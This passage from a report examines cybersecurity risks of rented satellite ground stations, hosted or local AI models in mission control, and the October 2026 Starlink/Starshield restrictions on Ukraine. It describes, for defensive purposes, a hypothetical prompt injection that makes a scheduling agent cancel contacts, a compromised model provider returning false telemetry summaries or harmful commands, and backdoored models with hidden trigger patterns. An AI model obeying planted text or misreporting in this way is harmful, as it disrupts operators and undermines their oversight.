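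The study therefore reports informed opinion. Actica did not test any provider's security or count attacks. Amazon Web Services, Google, KSAT and Viasat all contributed, so some of the favourable remarks about cloud services come from companies that sell them.

Several contributors thought the space sector's cybersecurity was still fairly immature, though improving. Much ground equipment dates from a time when stations had few outside connections and relied on obscurity for protection. Many organisations still transmit unencrypted commands or telemetry. One industry contributor said few teams use cryptographic checksums to check whether the software libraries they install were altered in transit.

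Some contributors said that nobody yet fully understands the effects of moving satellite command and control into the cloud. Known attacks by states and other capable groups have mostly hit systems outside the cloud. This is weak evidence that the cloud is safer, because cloud-based ground segments are newer and attackers have had less time to target them.

The study describes three ways to connect a ground station to the cloud:

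- In the "legacy" model, the cloud handles the schedule, and customers connect directly to the station's network, for example through a VPN. The provider has to trust them, because a customer may be able to reach the antenna controllers or other customers' systems.
- In the "API-access" model, customers send structured requests to software in the cloud. The software can reject a malformed request before it reaches the antenna, and customers never enter the station's network.
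- In the "full cloud" model, the antenna controller moves to the cloud too. Someone who disrupts the connection between the controller and the antenna can then spoil a contact without entering the station.

Each step adds interfaces an attacker could target, but the API-access model can be safer than a traditional station if the provider builds it well. The UK Government study also credits large cloud companies with better monitoring and stronger separation between customers. They separate customers with hypervisors, programs that run each customer's software in its own virtual machine.

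Access to many stations also makes a mission more resilient. NASA's small satellite ASTERIA used Amazon antennas in Oregon and Ohio, so a problem at one site would not necessarily end contact. More antennas help against jamming and local damage, but they don't protect against a fault in the provider's central software, which all the antennas may share.

### Shared responsibility and the customer's own account

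Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers. In ground station as a service (GSaaS), the provider is responsible for the buildings, antennas, infrastructure and separation between customers. The customer is responsible for its own applications, encryption, user accounts and legal obligations. The study warns that some duties, especially incident response, can go unassigned.

Suppose an operator gives an AI agent an account with its ground station provider so that the agent can look up contact times, but the account can also cancel contacts. If an attacker plants text that makes the agent cancel the next six contacts, the provider is not at fault, because its software authenticated the account and carried out a valid request. The operator loses a day of contact even though the agent had no access to the command system.

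Scheduling is therefore a form of privileged access. The agent's account should be able to read the schedule and propose changes, but cancellations should need a person's approval or have to pass a fixed rule. Such a rule might block any change that leaves the satellite without a contact for more than 12 hours.

The data that points the antenna needs similar protection, because an attacker who alters it can interrupt contact without a key and without changing any command. A satellite 800 km up crosses the sky at about half a degree per second when it is overhead. Shifting the times in its orbit file by two seconds therefore points the dish about one degree away from it. A five-metre dish has a narrow enough beam at 8 GHz to lose the signal at that angle, though some antennas correct the error by following the satellite's signal.

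### What a compromised provider could do

According to the UK Government study, a dishonest or compromised provider could disrupt connections, and could read or damage data that lacks strong encryption and integrity checks. The table applies this to three designs, based on inference from how authentication on the radio link works rather than on tests.

The first design assumes that the operator runs mission control itself and that the satellite supports encryption, authentication codes and sequence numbers for both commands and telemetry.

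| Could the provider... | Operator encrypts and authenticates first | Provider holds the keys | Provider also hosts mission control and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read commands and telemetry? | No, apart from headers, sizes and times | Yes | Yes |
| Delay them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drop them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay an old command? | No, if the satellite has already accepted it | Yes, with a new sequence number and code | Yes |
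| Alter a command? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Originate a command? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Falsify telemetry? | No, apart from fields that the code does not cover | Yes | Yes, including the archive |
| Hide what it has done? | Partly, by blaming weather or faults | Yes, unless the operator has another source of telemetry | Yes, and it can rewrite the command history as well |

Giving the provider the command keys adds the most to its power over the spacecraft. Moving mission control and the AI to the provider after that adds hardly any more, but it leaves the operator without a means of noticing commands it didn't send. An operator that still runs mission control has its own list of the commands it sent. If it can receive telemetry through another company, it can compare that list with the satellite's count of accepted commands. When one provider hosts everything, the list, the count and the AI's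 summary of both all come from that provider.

A mission that authenticates only its commands lacks the full protection of the first design, because the provider could still use false telemetry to prompt a harmful command, as in the battery heater example.

The operator also needs to control who can copy its keys, even if a contract says it owns them. If it stores them on a rented virtual machine, an administrator at the cloud company might be able to copy them from the machine's memory. The operator should keep the keys on its own premises, or in hardware designed to prevent the cloud company's staff from extracting them.

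Some missions have to give the provider the link keys, perhaps because the provider supplies the whole ground system. The operator could then also sign each command with its own key and have the spacecraft check that signature. The provider could still read and drop commands but could not create valid ones. An old satellite would first need a software upload.

In the study's "full control" model, which is close to the last column of the table, a ground segment company flies the satellite from day to day, while the owner keeps the licences and receives the processed data. This may be sensible for an owner that wants images and has no flight controllers, but the owner should understand that it has handed over command authority.

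### Delays that cryptography does not prevent

Even the best design in the table lets the provider delay a command. Sending a harmless command with a higher sequence number would make the satellite reject the delayed one as too old, but a provider that carries every command can delay the harmless one too.

A provider could make a satellite fire its thrusters in the wrong part of its orbit by delaying an immediate thruster command. A satellite at an altitude of 800 km travels more than 2,200 km in five minutes, and a delay of that length can fit within one contact. Including an execution time and an expiry time in the authenticated command prevents this, as long as the satellite checks them against its own clock.

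Encryption makes it harder, but not impossible, to choose which commands to delay. A software upload is much larger than a heater command, and a burst of traffic shortly after a public collision warning probably contains a manoeuvre command.

The study suggests using more than one provider. If two companies each fail on 2% of contacts and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.04% of contacts. But if half of each company's failures come from outages of a cloud platform they both use, both fail on more than 1% of contacts, over 25 times as many. The operator should therefore ask each company which cloud and network suppliers it depends on.

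Switching providers in an emergency is difficult because there are few GSaaS companies and their systems differ. The operator needs a contract, compatible equipment and any required radio licence in place beforehand. It should also run a real satellite contact through the backup provider from time to time, since a long-unused connection may not work.

### A hosted AI model as another provider

Many AI models run on their developer's servers or in a cloud, and customers use them over the internet. An operator who connects such a model to mission control adds another supplier, although this one has no antenna and needs no key. What a compromised model provider could do depends on the connection:

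| The model can... | A compromised model provider could also... |
|---|---|
| Read selected telemetry | Copy that telemetry and return a false summary |
| Draft commands for a gate | Propose harmful commands, or withhold useful ones |
| Use a tool that sends commands | Originate any command that the tool allows |

The arrangement in the last row would undo much of the protection from keeping the keys in-house, because the operator's own software would authenticate whatever the model sent. The operator therefore needs a command gate that it controls just as much when the model belongs to someone else.

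Using a hosted model also sends data out of the control centre. Telemetry can show how much propellant a satellite has left, when it will manoeuvre and which unit is failing, all of which would interest a competitor or an enemy. A question about one battery, for example, rarely requires the whole archive, so the operator can limit the exposure by sending only the relevant parameters and leaving out the satellite's name and exact times.

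The contract should state how long the supplier keeps the data, whether it trains models on them, and when its support staff may read them. It should state the same for any integrations. If a connector lets the hosted model search the operator's files, somebody has to store the login it uses, and an attacker who steals that login can reach the files without going through the model.

An update from the supplier can also change how a model behaves. A new version may diagnose faults better but more readily follow instructions planted in its input. Where the supplier offers a version that will not change, the operator should use it and test any replacement before switching.

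Such a test could replay old anomalies, normal passes and examples of hostile text. It has to be fairly large to provide useful evidence about rare mistakes. If a model got 300 independent cases right, the operator could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar ones. If it got all of only 30 cases right, the failure rate could still be nearly 10% at the same confidence level. The operator should also run each case several times, since the answers can vary.

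Finally, the service can stop if the supplier has an outage, suspends the account, obeys a government order or retires the model. Contributors to the UK Government study also worried about this with cloud services in general, particularly forced upgrades and discontinued products, and wanted suppliers to guarantee support for long missions. Terra was still sending data more than 20 years after its launch, and no operator should expect a language model to remain available for that long.

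Losing the connection to an agent halfway through a procedure can be dangerous, whereas losing an advisory model is only inconvenient. Suppose the agent switches off a propellant heater to save power and is due to switch it back on before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, but loses its connection first. Operators may not know that a second command is needed. The agent should therefore submit the complete command sequence, including a safe way to abandon it, before the first step, so that ordinary mission control software can finish the procedure without the model.

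Controllers also need to stay able to work without the model. A team could switch it off for one shift a month and see which tasks take longer or go undone.

### Running a model locally

An operator can instead run a model on its own computers, as the DLR team did in its experiment with a simulated satellite. Telemetry then stays in the building, the model changes only when the operator changes it, and no outside company can switch it off. The model also works when the internet connection is down, when a control team may need help most.

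In return, the operator takes on all the maintenance. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. One with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which usually requires several expensive processors. Somebody has to patch the software that runs the model, replace failed hardware, test new versions and be available when the system breaks at night. The operator also needs a second machine if the control team depends on the first.

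Local models have supply-chain problems too. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released, but not that the file is safe. The competition on hidden patterns in spacecraft forecasting models showed that a poisoned model can behave almost normally until one of those patterns appears in its input data.

A smaller local model may also be easier to manipulate. In the AuthGuard-R tests, Qwen2.5 7B, which is small enough to run locally, followed more planted text as the planner than a hosted Claude model did. Two models are too few for a general rule, but an operator should not assume that a model is safer because it runs locally.

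Small teams have a hard choice between running their own servers and using a large supplier's service. The UK Government study found that smaller companies often give security a low priority because they lack money and staff. A badly maintained university server may be easier to break into than a large supplier's service. A small team could use a hosted model for manuals and published procedures, keep live telemetry away from it, and leave commanding to people and fixed software.

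Renting a cloud server and running an openly available model on it is a compromise. The operator controls the model version, and the model's developer does not receive the data. The cloud company could still read the data or stop the service, so it takes the model provider's place in the table above.

### The Starlink restrictions of October 2026

A supplier's service can change suddenly, as Ukraine's armed forces found in October 2026. They control some of their drones with SpaceX satellite terminals, which use the company's commercial Starlink network and its military service, Starshield. On the night of 13–14 October, terminals began losing their connections when they moved too fast.

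UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) cites a Ukrainian defence ministry source who said that SpaceX set a 160 km/h limit without warning. However, units recorded lost connections at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h. *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) reports that one corps lost connections for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h.

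The limit disrupted medium-range strikes and the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. It did not affect Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian refineries in the same way, because the drones used in those strikes communicate by other means.

The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that President Trump declared the problem solved on 22 October, but Ukrainian officials still saw restrictions the next day. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said both systems were working at more than 400 km/h. The restrictions had therefore lasted about ten days.

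Nobody has publicly established who ordered the cuts to Ukraine's Starshield service. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* cites a Reuters report that attributes the order to the White House. Vanguard's *Elon Musk ordered reduction in Starshield services for Ukraine* (2026) carries AFP's account of a Wall Street Journal report that attributes it to Musk. Both original reports rely on anonymous officials. Republic World's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine's Military Starlink Network Slowdown* includes further denials from Washington.

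| Source | Account of the decision |
|---|---|
| Officials quoted by Reuters | The Defense Department received instructions from the White House |
| Officials and others quoted by the Wall Street Journal | Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, ordered the limit |
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield |
| President Trump | He did not order it, and he did not think Musk had |
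| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon changed nothing, and the terms of service give Starlink the option |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Nobody at the White House ordered it, and Ukraine has no access to Starshield |

Rubio's claim about Starshield contradicts Ukraine's account. Musk later accused Ukraine of breaking commercial Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes, but denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield. Even which service was affected is therefore in dispute. *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, still describes responsibility as unclear and says US Democrats want an investigation.

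On 12 November, Jewett (2026) reported in *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* that President Zelenskyy had told European leaders about new limits on Ukraine's access to Starshield.

### What security chiefs and governments want from suppliers

Space industry security chiefs discussed the October disruption at a meeting in Reston, Virginia. They called for clear service terms and sovereign control, according to *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026). Sovereign control generally means that a country can run the systems it depends on without another country's permission.

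In London Loves Business' *‘Musk cannot be allowed to call the shots’*, Andrius Kubilius, the European commissioner for defence and space, emphasises contracts, warning that Starlink could lose European governments' confidence if it does not deliver what they pay for. Poland pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, while Ukraine's army depends on the service.

The disruption affected user terminals on the ground and in the air. There is no report that anyone lost command of a Starlink satellite or interfered with another operator's spacecraft. A fixed ground station would not have triggered the speed limit. The case is therefore not evidence that rented ground stations are likely to fail or that SpaceX would restrict a satellite operator's commands.

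It does show that a supplier's network can impose a new restriction on a whole group of users overnight, and that those users may be unable to find out who made the decision. A GSaaS company could similarly restrict contacts by customer, country or type of satellite. A model provider could refuse certain requests or disable an agent's tools. None of these restrictions requires a break-in, and they may be requested by a government that the customer cannot negotiate with.

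Clear, practical contract terms would help. A satellite operator's contract could name who may order a suspension, require notice except in defined emergencies, and give the operator access to logs afterwards. It could also guarantee a minimum service during a dispute, such as enough contacts to avoid collisions and put the satellite into a safe state. A contract for a hosted model could similarly guarantee time to export records and move to another system.

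However, a contract cannot restore lost contact with a satellite. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 150 times in ten days, and legal action may have barely started by then. The operator needs a second route that the first supplier cannot switch off, and a satellite that can stay safe without ground commands until that route works.

### Licences, voluntary standards and European duties

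Britain had no dedicated rules for ground station infrastructure when the UK Government study came out in August 2025. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses satellite operators and can ask how they manage the risks from rented stations. It can then attach conditions to the licence, even if the station is abroad and the authority has no power over the company that runs it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, licenses radio frequency use, including by rented antennas in the UK.

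The UK Space Agency was preparing a voluntary scheme for ground segments at the time, with bronze, silver and gold levels. Organisations would assess themselves first, and the agency would pay for an independent audit. Most contributors preferred this kind of guidance to strict rules, partly because compliance is expensive for small companies. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules.

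The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers both cloud providers and the operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services. It requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their direct suppliers and service providers. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law.

NIS2 sets no rule on who should hold a satellite's keys or whether a hosted model may draft commands, so the operators it covers have to assess those risks and justify their own choices. The directive excludes most small companies, so a start-up with one CubeSat may have no direct duty under it. Its ground station provider might have one, but that would not stop the start-up from handing over the keys.
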